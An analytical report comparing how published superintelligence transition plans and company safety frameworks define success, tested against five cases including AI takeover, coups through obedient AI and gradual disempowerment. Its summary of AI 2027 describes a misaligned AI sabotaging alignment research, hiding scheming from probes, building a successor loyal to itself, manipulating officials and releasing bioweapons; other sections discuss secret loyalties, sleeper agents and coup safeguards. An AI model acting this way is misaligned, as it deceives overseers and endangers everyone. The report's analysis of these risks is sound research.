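# How published superintelligence transition plans define success and what their criteria leave out

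## Transition plans, success conditions and five test cases

Superintelligence is AI that is much better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Several very rich companies are trying to build it, as Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang observed in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), and some people close to the work expect it soon. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, expected it by the end of the decade in *Situational Awareness* (2024). *AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting nonprofit, has it arriving in 2030 unless the American and Chinese governments step in.

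A small literature discusses how to get through the arrival of superintelligence. Its central documents are transition plans, which are published documents that set out what people should do from now until superintelligence exists or governments have ruled it out. Every plan has an explicit or implied idea of success, and these ideas differ a great deal. Aschenbrenner wants the United States to build superintelligence before China does and to keep it under control. ControlAI, an organisation that campaigns against building superintelligence at all, wants nobody to build it for at least twenty years. Either goal could be met in a world that most people would hate to live in, so this report examines exactly what each plan would count as success.

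### Plans, forecasts and safety frameworks

One group has published both a forecast of what it thinks will happen and a plan for what it thinks should happen, in almost the same format. The forecast, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), is a dated story in which AI overtakes humans at every task by the end of 2027. It has two endings, one where the leading company races on and one where it slows down. *AI 2027* aims for predictive accuracy and offers no recommendations, a warning repeated in a box beside the fork in the story. The slowdown ending is the group's best guess at how humans might stay in control from that starting point. The group rejects many of the choices made in that ending, though it does think slowing down is better than racing.

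Like *AI 2027*, *AI 2040* (whose full title includes *Plan A*) is a story told through dated events. Four of its six authors also worked on *AI 2027*, but this time they present the story as a recommendation. Axios' *First look* (2026) summarized the proposal as a verified slowdown, joined by both the United States and China, that would delay superintelligence until 2040.

A document's appearance is a poor guide to whether it is a plan or a scenario. Government officials write scenarios too, and the British Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) carries a notice that it is not a statement of policy. A single document can also be both. Scott Alexander, a blogger who co-wrote *AI 2027* and contributed some of the writing to its successor, explains in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that America makes only good choices in the newer story because the writers decided it would,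 while every other country behaves as they think it really would. The story's recommendation to the American government therefore depends on a forecast of how other countries would behave.

A company's safety framework is narrower than either, because it is a standing set of rules for the company's own models. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) exists to track and prepare for capabilities that bring new risks of severe harm. Fortune (2025) described these dangers as models that help someone make a biological weapon, assist hackers, or improve themselves and escape human control. The rules in such a framework say which safeguards the company needs if a model reaches a given capability, but they don't define an end state. A company could follow them for a hundred years and still leave open who ends up running the country. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, fits parts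 of the same approach to European and Californian law, and Google DeepMind has had a comparable Frontier Safety Framework since 2024.

Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap falls somewhere in between. It is part of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's rules on catastrophic risk, but it also sets dated goals and describes what should be in place by the time AI can do the work of large, top-tier research teams. The roadmap ends at about that point, which Anthropic thinks could come as soon as early 2027.

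Nobody wrote the frameworks as plans, so it would be unfair to judge them as plans. The comparison includes them because the companies building the most capable systems have committed to following them. It includes *AI 2027* because the ending that forecasters call hopeful shows what they would count as a good outcome.

| Document | Author | Date | Aim in one line |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Situational Awareness* | Aschenbrenner | June 2024 | Get the United States to superintelligence ahead of China, with its secrets safe and the AI under control |
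| *A Narrow Path* | ControlAI | October 2024 | Stop anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years, and use the time to build institutions and science |
| *Superintelligence Strategy* | Hendrycks and colleagues | March 2025 | Deter bids for AI dominance, keep dangerous AI from terrorists, stay competitive |
| *AI 2027* | Kokotajlo and colleagues | April 2025 | Predict how superhuman AI might arrive (a forecast) |
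| *AI 2040: Plan A* | AI Futures Project | July 2026 | Delay superintelligence to 2040 through a US–China deal that both sides can verify |
| Frontier Safety Roadmap | Anthropic | February 2026, goals revised October 2026 | Set public, mostly dated goals for security, safeguards, alignment and policy |
| Preparedness Framework, version 2 | OpenAI | April 2025 | Track and prepare for capabilities that could cause severe harm |
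| Frontier Governance Framework | OpenAI | May 2026 | Show how the company's safety practices match new laws |
| Frontier Safety Framework | Google DeepMind | May 2024, revised since | Spot dangerous capabilities early and apply safeguards |

### Two kinds of success condition

A success condition is what a plan says must be true for it to have worked. It can take two forms. An avoidance condition holds as long as a named event does not happen, as when an airline calls a day good if no plane crashes. An outcome condition holds when the world reaches a described state and stays in it, as when the airline calls a day good if everyone arrives where they meant to go. An airline that grounds its whole fleet, or lands every passenger safely in the wrong city, meets the avoidance condition but not the outcome condition.

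Avoidance conditions and outcome conditions require different checks, even though it is easy to reword "no takeover" as "humans stay in control". An avoidance condition holds as long as a single kind of event never happens, whatever else happens in the meantime, so checking it only means watching for that event. To check an outcome condition, somebody first has to say what the good state consists of and then look for it. "Humans stay in control" becomes an outcome condition once its author explains which humans stay in control, and of what. Without that explanation, it usually means the same as "no takeover".

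Avoidance conditions are no worse than outcome conditions. They are easier to agree on and enforce, and a plan that fails to avoid catastrophe can't reach a good outcome. Most people who think about plans want some of each. In *Five plans for navigating the intelligence explosion*, Parikh lists what a good plan should deliver, and most of the items are avoidance conditions: no catastrophically misaligned AI, no openings for catastrophic misuse, no nuclear war, and no state coming close to seizing power. The list also includes a hope that humanity will achieve vast flourishing, which is an outcome condition and by far the vaguest item.

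In the plain sense, an AI system is aligned if it reliably pursues what its developers or users intend. Some of these writers mean more by the word. Anthropic's alignment goal is that its models cause no harm on their own initiative and keep to its Constitution, a document on the values and conduct the company wants from Claude. Alexander imagines "fully aligned" AIs that would refuse to fire nuclear missiles for someone attempting a coup, even though the person giving the order intends them to fire. The plain sense is more useful here because it separates two questions that the richer senses combine, whether AI does what somebody wants and who that somebody is. AI that is aligned in the plain sense could serve a dictator. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, from a research group that studies the transition, also points out that aligned superintelligence could solve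 some of the coming problems, but others, such as agreeing how to share power, need an answer before it exists.

"Loss of control" is similarly ambiguous. Hendrycks and colleagues use it for a rogue AI that someone releases, automated research that advances faster than its safeguards, and a society that slowly comes to depend on machines it can no longer switch off. The last case doesn't require any AI to disobey anyone. AI takeover, by contrast, means AI systems seizing control against the will of the people who built or governed them.

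### Reading a success condition off a document

Few of these documents have a section headed "success", so readers have to infer the success condition. The best evidence is a direct statement of aim. Aschenbrenner closes the series with a chapter, *Parting Thoughts*, whose principles include "America must lead" and "We need to not screw it up". ControlAI states its aim by asking what response to the risk of extinction would solve the problem for at least 20 years and lead to a stable world in which countries had agreed to the response and no one had imposed it. This aim combines a time-limited avoidance condition, the 20 years, with an outcome, the stable and agreed-upon world.

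When a document tells a story, the ending its writers call good is nearly as informative as an explicit definition of success. In the hopeful ending of *AI 2027*, humans remain in control, so human control is at least part of what its writers hope for, whether or not they endorse the path to that ending.

The point at which a plan stops is weaker evidence. A plan that ends when safe superintelligence arrives may treat what follows as solved or as someone else's job, or it may leave it out for more mundane reasons. Alexander reports that the *AI 2040* team moved its account of humanity's future in space from the main text to an epilogue and a supplement because it feared that policymakers in Washington would find talk of auctioning galaxies too weird. Someone who read only the main text could wrongly conclude that the team had never thought about the matter.

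Some groups also track quantities. An October 2026 entry in *Previous goals*, Anthropic's archive of finished roadmap goals, concerns how well the company can attack its own defences against misuse. *AI 2040* gives figures for a "citizen's dividend", a yearly payment to everyone from the wealth that AI creates. The first measures security and the second measures income, so neither directly measures how much say people have.

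A plan may leave out a danger that the company behind it takes seriously. Anthropic describes its roadmap as covering some of its highest-priority goals, and it withholds parts of the text from the public, partly to avoid helping attackers. OpenAI explained that it left AI's power to persuade people out of its Preparedness Framework because the risk did not meet the framework's definition of severe harm. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a critical review that reproduces the explanation, finds the argument weak. But the argument is about what belongs in the document, and OpenAI could hold it while worrying a good deal about persuasion. An omission is therefore much better evidence of how a plan defines success than of what the company fears.

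We test each success condition by assuming it has been met exactly as written, then asking whether the world could still look like one of the five cases below. If it could, the condition allows that case, even if the people who wrote the plan would strongly dislike the result.

### The five cases

1. Misaligned AI seizes control. AI systems whose goals differ from their makers' take over weapons, money and infrastructure against everyone's will. No one is able to switch them off or win back what they have taken.

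2. Stolen or misused AI causes a catastrophe. A terrorist group copies a company's model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model, and whoever copies them has the model. The group strips out the safeguards and gets help designing a pathogen that kills millions.

3. A small group rules through obedient AI. A head of government and a few executives command AI systems that do the work of soldiers, police and civil servants and never refuse an order. Almost everyone else loses any meaningful say in the decisions that shape their lives, which is how 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, from a nonprofit that gives careers advice, describes the stakes.

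4. AI is aligned, the laws stand and nobody seizes power. Elections take place on time and most people live comfortably. But AI does nearly all the work and shapes nearly all the decisions, and people's work, votes and spending steer almost nothing.

5. Citizens knowingly vote to give aligned AI the last word on some matters. They have argued about it for years and understand what they are giving up. The use of nuclear weapons is on the list, while taxes and schools stay with elected politicians.

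Each of the first three cases involves a culprit and a specific event (a takeover, a theft or a coup), so a plan can include a condition against that event. Conditions for the last two cases are harder to write, for different reasons.

The fourth case is usually called gradual disempowerment. People lose influence over the economy, the state and culture step by step as AI replaces them, and nobody seizes anything. Hendrycks and colleagues sketch something close to it, in which firms hand management to AI because they would lose business if they refused, and people lose control through "a series of small, apparently sensible decisions". A success condition that only rules out takeover, theft or a coup would be met throughout. To catch this case, a plan has to specify how much influence people should keep and how to tell whether they still have it. It also has to state whether the case is a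 failure at all. If everyone is safe, rich and free under the law, some readers will call it a success, and they will want to know whether influence matters for its own sake or only because people without it may later lose their safety, wealth and freedom.

The fifth case is a handover, a deliberate grant to AI systems of final authority over some decisions. In Alexander's account of *AI 2040*, aligned AIs get the final say over the nuclear arsenal in about 2040, while presidents still run day-to-day policy. This would fail a condition that humans keep the final say over everything, but it would pass a condition against takeover, since nobody's will was overridden. Neither condition covers whether later voters can take the power back, even though people born after the vote had no say in it.

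A condition that handles one of these cases correctly tends to fail on the other. One that requires substantial human influence may rule out the referendum as well as the drift, while one that requires only consent may allow the drift, because people consented to every step. Considering intention might help distinguish the two. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* allows that people could plan for a future they do not control and try to make it a good one, though it considers this very hard and gives especially poor odds to a society that loses control unintentionally. But intention is difficult to identify in the fourth case, because nobody chose the overall outcome. It resulted from separate free choices, such as a firm buying a better manager or a voter taking a machine's advice.

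## No takeover by AI systems or by a small group

The simplest success condition for a transition plan is that nobody takes over. It has to cover both AI takeover, as in case 1, and concentration of power, as in case 3, where a person or small group uses obedient AI to gain lasting control over everyone else. Better alignment makes case 1 less likely, since the AI in that case has stopped following orders, but does nothing by itself to prevent case 3. It may even make case 3 more likely, because someone trying to seize power would want AI that reliably obeys them.

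A takeover by AI systems and a takeover by a small group can be hard to tell apart from outside. Readers of Forethought's *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) raised an example in which AIs help a politician seize a country and are certain to end up in control eventually, but for now let him believe he is in charge because it suits them. By the definitions above, this is an AI takeover if the AIs would refuse an order that mattered to them. Nobody can find that out while the politician and the AIs happen to have the same goals, which is a practical reason to rule out both kinds of takeover at once.

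### *AI 2027* up to the vote

*AI 2027* describes both dangers in detail. Millions of people have read it, including Vice President Vance, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. Eli Lifland, one of its authors, said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the team wanted the story to be as plausible as possible at that level of detail. Any single path described so precisely is unlikely to come true, so the scenario is more useful for its account of how a takeover could happen than for its dates.

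In the story, an American company called OpenBrain uses each of its AI models to speed up research on the next. Chinese spies steal the weights of one model, Agent-2, and the leading Chinese company, DeepCent, then stays roughly two months behind. By September 2027, OpenBrain is running 300,000 copies of Agent-4 at about 50 times human thinking speed. The company makes a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week, and its human staff can barely follow.

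Agent-4 is misaligned because its training mostly rewarded success at difficult tasks and, outside a narrow area, couldn't distinguish honest answers from answers that only looked honest. It intends to build a successor that serves Agent-4 instead of the Spec, OpenBrain's written statement of how its models should behave. An older model finds that Agent-4 gets better at some alignment tasks when researchers add random noise to it, as if the noise were disrupting deliberate sabotage. Probes of its internal activity also detect a suspicious amount of thinking about deception and takeover. Kokotajlo and colleagues, however, think it very plausible that nobody would catch such scheming.

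A whistleblower talks to the *New York Times*, and the White House sets up an Oversight Committee of company leaders and government officials. Worried researchers ask the committee to stop using Agent-4. Their colleagues answer that the evidence is inconclusive and that a pause could let China take the lead. The committee votes 6–4, and the story has a different ending depending on which side wins, so two members changing their votes would change the ending.

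### The race ending

If the committee votes to carry on, OpenBrain applies quick fixes that make the warning signs disappear. Agent-4 designs Agent-5 solely to make the world safe for Agent-4. Agent-5 gives superb advice, trades favours and lobbies officials, who grant it more autonomy because nothing bad has happened yet. It could plausibly launch a coup at the end of 2027, but people might still be able to shut it down, so it works through existing institutions instead.

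In 2029 the United States and China agree to replace their AIs with a jointly designed successor, Consensus-1, which is supposed to want both countries to flourish. The agreement is really a bargain between the two countries' AIs, both of which are misaligned. By then most people live on a luxurious basic income or go through the motions of a job, and to most of them "it looks like alignment was solved". In mid-2030 Consensus-1 releases biological weapons that kill nearly everyone within hours.

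The takeover in this ending is hard to date. Kokotajlo and colleagues put the last plausible chance for human control in December 2027, about two and a half years before the killing. Someone watching for a takeover during those years would have seen no sign of one. Living standards would not have revealed it either, because the two endings describe the economy of 2028 in almost the same words. In both, people lose their jobs, but AIs in government manage the change so well that nobody minds.

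People also consented to nearly every step. Generals chose to put Agent-5 into the military, and governments let Consensus-1 build factories where people had been living. A definition of takeover therefore has to treat consent that AI systems obtain by deception as invalid. Otherwise, a story in which everyone dies would include no takeover until shortly before the end.

### The slowdown ending

If the committee votes to slow down, OpenBrain cuts off the shared memory through which Agent-4's copies coordinate. Researchers question the copies separately, catch them in contradictory lies and shut the model down. They then build Safer-1, which reasons in readable English. It is still misaligned, but any serious plotting would show up in its written thoughts. The researchers study those thoughts and find a training method that produces an aligned model, Safer-2. Its descendant Safer-4, finished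 in April 2028, is superintelligent.

Very few people control these systems. The President uses emergency powers to shut down the AI projects of the five next-largest American companies, and OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power rises from 20% to 50%. The enlarged Oversight Committee consists of five to ten technology executives and five to ten officials, including the President. The full committee must approve any change to the Spec, and every member can read the logs of everyone else's conversations with the AI, so that no one can secretly use it to plot against the others.

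In Kokotajlo and colleagues' account, some of the people in a position to take over the world fantasise about it. Nobody tries, because some of those who could aren't sociopaths, and the sociopaths fear that their allies or the AIs would betray them. Secret loyalties are also harder to hide in models that think in English.

The 2028 election is mostly fair, because the committee gives both major parties the same access to superintelligent campaign advice. Its members do this partly out of idealism and partly because they know a colleague could go to the press. The opposition candidate wants Congress to control the AIs. The Vice President, who wins the election, replies that Congress would be too slow and gives no details about the committee.

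Within a few years, AIs and robots are on course to do almost everything. Some people hold makeshift government jobs and others collect a generous basic income. Poverty disappears even in developing countries, but wealth inequality rises sharply, and even the richest tycoon ranks below the small group that controls the AIs. The government gets almost all its revenue from AI companies. People rely on superintelligent advisers on their phones, which try to answer honestly "except on certain topics".

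Other countries fare worse as independent states. DeepCent's newest model is secretly misaligned and offers to betray China. Safer-4 agrees to divide the resources of space with it and tells the White House everything. In 2030 the two countries' AIs help bring about a bloodless coup in China, followed by democratic elections. Similar things happen elsewhere, and countries join a world government with United Nations branding and obvious American control. AI systems helped overthrow China's government, which is an AI takeover under the definition used here, even if many readers welcome the elections that followed. The more hopeful of the two endings therefore fails a worldwide "no takeover" condition.

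*AI 2027* also leaves open who rules at the end. Kokotajlo and colleagues doubt that the committee can keep the real power while staying out of politics. If its members disagree, one faction may alert Congress, and control could then spread to the public. But members may also be ambitious, or afraid of what superintelligent investigators would find in their past, and the AI could offer them a very safe route to permanent rule. The team considers both outcomes plausible and guesses that the members would have settled the matter among themselves by 2028. 80,000 Hours summarises the story more bleakly, as ending in either extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. That goes further than the story, which doesn't say whether the committee gives up its power.

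The team does not recommend the slowdown ending and says that it relies on optimistic technical assumptions about alignment, as well as on luck and "virtuous people winning power struggles". In *Thoughts on AI 2027*, a reviewer at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute praised the scenario but called the race ending the only realistic path and found "wildly optimistic miracles" in the slowdown. Kokotajlo and colleagues nevertheless suspect that Anthropic and OpenAI are aiming for something like the slowdown ending, and would like them to publish a scenario of their own.

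*AI 2027* doesn't state a success condition, so any condition has to be inferred. A fair reading of the slowdown ending is that success requires that AI systems not take over and that the people who command aligned AI not use it to end democracy. In the story's United States, the first requirement is met, but whether the second is met remains open. The writers don't recommend this ending, so it is weak evidence of what they would accept.

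### Why obedient AI makes a coup easier

Davidson and colleagues study the danger that the slowdown ending leaves unresolved. They consider AI that surpasses top human experts at the skills needed to seize power, such as weapons development, strategic planning and hacking. In their view, the people most likely to use it this way are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI projects, and even established democracies are at risk.

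The argument starts from the fact that even dictators need help. They rely on soldiers to fight, officials to carry out orders and workers to keep the economy going, and all of these people have some power to refuse. A ruler who can replace them with AI no longer needs their cooperation. Strikes and civil disobedience lose much of their force, and the ruler can eventually replace the supporters who made the coup possible.

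One of the three risk factors the paper identifies is an AI workforce that is openly loyal to a single leader. For example, a head of state might insist that military AI put the leader's commands above the law. Armed forces would probably be cautious about fully autonomous weapons, but competition with other countries could rush them into deployment.

AI systems could also have secret loyalties. A chief executive whose staff are mostly AIs could tell them to make the next generation of AIs loyal to the chief executive personally. That generation would do the same to its successor, and eventually the military would be buying systems secretly loyal to the chief executive. Researchers have already built "sleeper agents", AI systems that conceal their real goals until they can act on them. This shows that hidden loyalties are possible, but not that they would survive a determined audit of a military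 system.

The remaining risk factor is exclusive access, in which a few people have AI far better than anyone else's. They might use it to design weapons, break into the army's robots or look for loopholes in the constitution. They wouldn't need to control the whole army, since coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep the rest from intervening.

Training AI to obey the law does not fully prevent a small group from taking over. Kokotajlo and colleagues describe a company whose Spec tells its AIs to follow the chief executive's orders. The chief executive orders them to make the next generation secretly and wholeheartedly loyal. This order probably wouldn't even be illegal, so law-abiding AIs might carry it out. Every AI in this chain is aligned in the plain sense that it reliably does what its developer's leader intends, and the plan depends on that reliability.

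The safeguards in *AI-enabled coups* restrict what anyone can order an AI to do and help others notice attempts to get around those limits. Auditors would check models for secret loyalties, developers would be open about what their systems can do, and companies would monitor AI activity and stop insiders from tampering with training. Much of this would also help prevent AI takeover. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo and colleagues add that developers could train AIs to refuse to help anyone secretly change the goals of future AIs. In a constitutional crisis, military systems could follow their best reading of the law or leave the matter to human soldiers. Wide access to powerful AI would also keep any one faction from getting too far ahead.

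Davidson and colleagues concede that a powerful leader could dismantle many of these protections on the way to a coup. They put more trust in measures that no one person can remove, such as government oversight and terms of service that the software enforces. In the discussion of *AI-enabled coups*, a reader pointed out that oversight can go wrong too, since a cynical government might respond to the paper's warning by installing its own allies to supervise the AI companies.

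Another proposal in that discussion was to give AI its own values so that it would refuse to serve a bad purpose. The objection was that if developers got those values wrong, it might be impossible to correct them later. An AI that can refuse a coup leader might also refuse people it should obey, and an AI takeover could begin that way.

### Whether one takeover could prevent the other

Some readers of *AI-enabled coups* asked whether a human coup might be less bad than an AI takeover. Suppose an AI takeover would destroy all of the future's value and a human takeover would destroy a tenth of it. If a coup removed the risk of AI takeover, anyone who put that risk above 10% should prefer the coup.

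The reply is that a plotter has to trust AI with the weapons and can't have many people watching it, because most people oppose the plot. If the AI then hands power to the plotter, it was probably aligned, so AI takeover was unlikely in that world anyway. The coup would mostly have replaced a world with no takeover. This seems largely right, although misaligned AIs might keep a human figurehead for a while because it was useful. The figure of a tenth is also open to dispute, because the post that introduced the paper suggests that one person ruling the world might be worse than AI takeover.

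### Whether existing checks and rival companies would be enough

A sceptic could reasonably think that seizing power would be harder than this suggests. Democracies have courts, legislatures, a free press and armies whose officers swear to uphold the constitution. Several companies build advanced AI, so anyone who tried to seize power with one company's system would face people using another's.

The *AI 2027* team's later work gives some support to the objection about rivals. The original story assumed that one company would dominate American AI. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) notes that several companies were competing for the lead at the start of 2026, and it presents a new scenario in which OpenBrain has two strong competitors only a month behind.

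But a one-month lead could become a large gap, since at Agent-4's pace of a year's progress every week, a month is worth about four years of algorithmic progress at the old speed. The gap might matter less if the leader soon hit diminishing returns, as Kokotajlo and colleagues expect of Agent-4's basic design. Governments can also remove competition, as the President does in the slowdown ending by merging the companies. Rival companies also offer little protection against a head of state who already commands an automated army, since a company with an equally capable model may have no weapons.

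Rival AIs don't necessarily protect people either. In both endings of *AI 2027*, the American and Chinese systems make a deal, and in the race ending the humans on both sides don't know its real terms. A few developers, or their AIs, could therefore rule together even though competition keeps any one developer from ruling alone.

The objection about courts and armies is stronger for now, because these institutions still consist of people who can refuse to take part. In the slowdown ending, fear of a whistleblower similarly helps keep the election fair. Davidson and colleagues would answer that this protection weakens as AI replaces those people, so they want safeguards in place before AI can meaningfully help with a coup. Their argument is about incentives, and nobody has yet seen a coup of this kind succeed or fail. The argument is a good reason to preserve the existing checks while they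 work, but it gives little idea of how likely such a coup is.

### Testing a "no takeover" condition

A condition that covers both kinds of takeover could require that no AI system take control against the will of the people who built or govern it, and that no person or small group use AI to gain lasting control over everyone else. Consent obtained by deception would not count.

Case 3 fails this condition, although it would have passed one that ruled out only AI takeover. The wording "gain lasting control" matters because a condition that ruled out only coups would allow the head of government and the executives to acquire their power lawfully. The Oversight Committee gets its position in much the same way, through contracts and emergency powers.

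Case 5 passes because the handover had informed consent. Some citizens voted against it, so "the will of the people" has to mean the outcome of a fair procedure, not unanimous agreement. A real referendum would be harder to judge than this imagined one, because the public in the race ending also trusts its AI and would probably have voted for a handover by a large majority. Anyone checking the condition would need good evidence from before the vote that the AI was aligned, and that evidence could not come mainly from the AI.

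Case 4 also meets this criterion. The AI does what its users intend, so no AI system has taken control against anyone's will. No president, general or executive has lasting control over everyone else either. None of the models has secret loyalties for an auditor to find.

The slowdown ending could turn into case 4 if things went well and the Oversight Committee handed its power to Congress. AIs and robots would still do nearly all the work, the government would still depend on AI companies for revenue, and people would still ask the AI on their phones how to live. Kokotajlo and colleagues have their characters wonder whether to debate an alternative, and whether asking the AI to guide that debate would amount to letting it decide.

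Case 4 would fail if a stricter author counted the AI's enormous influence as "control", but that author would have to say how much influence is too much. Case 4 may also be less stable than it looks. In the interview that 80,000 Hours summarises, Kokotajlo argues that people who lose their jobs also lose political power, because governments have less reason to care about citizens who are "just mouths to feed". If a government eventually acted on that and a small group took over, the condition would fail only after the public had lost most of its means to resist.

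## No theft, no misuse and no defeat by a rival state

Case 2 meets the "no takeover" condition because the terrorists who release the pathogen don't control anybody afterwards. A plan that ruled out only takeovers would therefore have to treat millions of deaths as compatible with success. Two plans avoid this problem by treating superintelligence as a matter of national security. In both, the main ways to fail include theft or misuse of AI and defeat by a rival state.

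Aschenbrenner's plan and the plan by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang both assume that AI could soon do AI research by itself and make ten years of progress in one, and both compare the result to nuclear weapons. But Aschenbrenner wants America to win the race to superintelligence, while Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think that any country that seriously tries to win will provoke its rivals into sabotage.

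### Why Aschenbrenner wants a lead

Situational Awareness' *V. Parting Thoughts* ends with questions that show what Aschenbrenner wants to achieve. They include "Will the free world prevail?", "Will we tame superintelligence, or will it tame us?" and, last, whether humanity will avoid destroying itself. These goals are mostly about avoiding bad outcomes, and even "prevail" mainly means that China's government doesn't get superintelligence first.

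The argument for an American lead starts from how quickly AI could improve. In the *Situational Awareness* chapter *II. From AGI to Superintelligence*, hundreds of millions of human-level AIs take over AI research and make a decade of algorithmic progress in a year or less. This is usually called an intelligence explosion.

In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to fit a century of military progress into less than ten years, so a small lead could decide a war. His example is the Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, but the American-led coalition was 20 to 30 years ahead in technology and won the ground war in 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people, while Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000. With superintelligence, a lead of one to three years could be just as decisive, and might even let the leader destroy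 an enemy's nuclear weapons before the enemy could fire them. Hendrycks and colleagues are a little more cautious, because a country that knows how to build a perfect missile defence still needs the factories to build it.

A thief could erase the lead quickly, so much of the series is about security. In *Lock Down the Labs*, part of Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner wants to protect both model weights and algorithmic secrets, the companies' methods for training better models. He thinks stealing the secrets could help a rival as much as having 10 to 100 times more computing power. The secrets also need protection sooner than the weights, because companies discover them years before anyone has a superintelligence to steal. In June 2024 he warned that American companies would leak the crucial secrets to China within 12 to 24 months unless security improved.

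In *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner worries most that China will steal the weights of an automated AI researcher just before the intelligence explosion. China could then start its own intelligence explosion, even if it had previously been far behind, and both countries would rush through the most dangerous period. The theft of Agent-2 in *AI 2027* is a milder version of this scenario.

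A longer lead would give the leader time to work on alignment. In the *IIIc. Superalignment* chapter of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner explains that companies align models partly by having people rate their answers, which stops working when people can't understand the answers, such as a million lines of code in a language the AI has just invented. He proposes aligning AI that is only somewhat smarter than people with several techniques, then having millions of copies of it work out how to align its successors. Isolated data centres, constant monitoring and models with no training in biology or chemistry would limit the damage if an attempt failed. He thinks the technical problem is solvable, though he admits that muddling through like this is in some sense a terrible plan.

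Aschenbrenner thinks a country with a two-year lead could pause for six months during the intelligence explosion, or move much of its computing power to alignment research, but a country with a two-month lead could not. A lead makes AI safer only if the country is willing to give up part of it. He complains that no company has shown much willingness to make significant sacrifices for safety. A government that believed a few months could decide a war would have a strong reason to keep its entire lead.

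### The government project

Situational Awareness sets out the institutional part of its plan in *IV. The Project*. Aschenbrenner expects the American government to take charge by 2027 or 2028, perhaps through a joint venture with AI companies and cloud providers. He calls this a prediction, but he also argues for it. Companies have their own security goals, but he thinks only a government could keep out Chinese intelligence. He also fears that a chief executive with superintelligence could overthrow the government without help from employees, since AI would have replaced most of them.

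According to *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, most of his technology and infrastructure forecasts had come true or were on course by May 2026, but most of the political steps he predicted had not happened. The companies had not merged, Congress had not appropriated trillions of dollars, the democracies had not formed a coordinated coalition, and the United States had loosened its export controls. Some of his deadlines run to the end of the decade, so some of these predictions could still come true. But if he is right that private companies can't protect their weights from China, the plan can't succeed without the project.

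He trusts the government with superintelligence because checks on its power have lasted for centuries. He points out that America's armed forces could already seize power, and that the country relies on courts, laws and generals who refuse illegal orders to prevent this. He suggests that the Senate should confirm the project's most important officials.

Automation weakens this argument, because a president with obedient robot soldiers wouldn't depend on the generals. Aschenbrenner makes the same point about foreign dictators and chief executives, but he doesn't explain what would replace the generals' ability to refuse orders in the United States. He asks how the project's checks and balances should work and says that almost nobody has tried to find out.

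### After the race

Aschenbrenner expects the 2030s to transform the world and produce a new international order, but he leaves discussion of them for "another time". The series contains some hints about who would decide what happens next and who would benefit.

Relations between countries get the most detail. Once it was clear that the United States would win, it would offer China a deal. The United States would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence. In exchange, China would accept safety rules and limits on the spread of dangerous technology. Other countries, including some that aren't democracies, would get a similar offer if they gave up their own superintelligence projects. America's democratic allies would help develop superintelligence and could act as a check on its use. Everyone else would share in the benefits but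 have little say in how the American-led order worked.

Inside the United States, the government would keep the military uses. Once "the initial peril has passed", private companies would develop the civilian ones in an open market. A market can spread new medicines and cheap goods widely, but people need money to buy them. Situational Awareness describes labour becoming fully automated and the economy perhaps growing by tens of percent a year. The chapters on the race and the project don't explain what people without jobs or shares would live on, or what bargaining power they would have.

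Aschenbrenner comes closest to stating an outcome condition when he explains why he values democracy. He says he doesn't know what the right values are, so he wants a society that can experiment, tolerate very different ways of life and correct its mistakes. That would be a good start on a description of success, but he doesn't connect it to how AI would govern or advise people. Situational Awareness treats the question of which values to give AI as important but separate from the technical problem of alignment.

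On the last page of the series he writes that soon "the AIs will be running the world", and he describes the people now in charge as its final stewards. That may be rhetoric, but he also expects billions of superintelligent agents to run the economy and the military, and he never explains how the public would correct a mistake those agents made on its behalf.

*Against Aschenbrenner* criticises him more broadly for heavily favouring national security when he decides what needs protecting. It also faults him for not seriously considering a pause and for being too pessimistic about international cooperation. The first criticism seems a fair description of the plan's priorities, but it is easy to overstate, because Aschenbrenner gives alignment a whole chapter and wants a lead partly for safety. His main omission is the life of ordinary citizens after their country has won.

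### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues reject the race. They think anyone who automates AI research at full speed will by default lose control of it. They also doubt that other countries would wait for the outcome. A giant American project in the desert would be visible from space, and China would have good reasons to attack it whether or not it was likely to succeed. China would be in danger along with everyone else if the Americans lost control of their superintelligence, and at the Americans' mercy if they kept control.

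*Superintelligence Strategy* calls the resulting stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. Any state that tries to dominate the world through AI can expect its rivals to disable the project. They could begin by spying on it, then secretly corrupt its training runs, then openly attack its computers or power supply. If all that failed, they could bomb the data centres or threaten something else the country valued. Building the data centres underground would take three to five times as long as building ordinary ones, and rivals could sabotage the construction.

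*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that this is already roughly the situation between the great powers, but that they need to manage it carefully. It recommends that each side say in advance how it would respond to particular actions. It also recommends that countries build large data centres far from cities and let inspectors confirm that a site is running ordinary AI services and not training a destabilising model. AI systems might do some of the inspecting, since they could report whether a site complied without revealing its secrets.

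*Superintelligence Strategy* defines success as avoiding three outcomes. No state gains a "strategic monopoly", no state causes a catastrophe by trying to gain one, and the threats meant to deter such attempts never lead to a wider war. The first condition is almost the opposite of Aschenbrenner's goal of a decisive American lead, which deterrence is supposed to prevent.

Critics have questioned whether the stand-off would work. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that MAIM depends on countries seeing each other's progress, and that reliable observation is harder than the proposal acknowledges. Poor observation could lead a country to miss a dangerous project or attack a harmless one. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, cites the proposal as an example of the hype about military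 AI's effect on deterrence.

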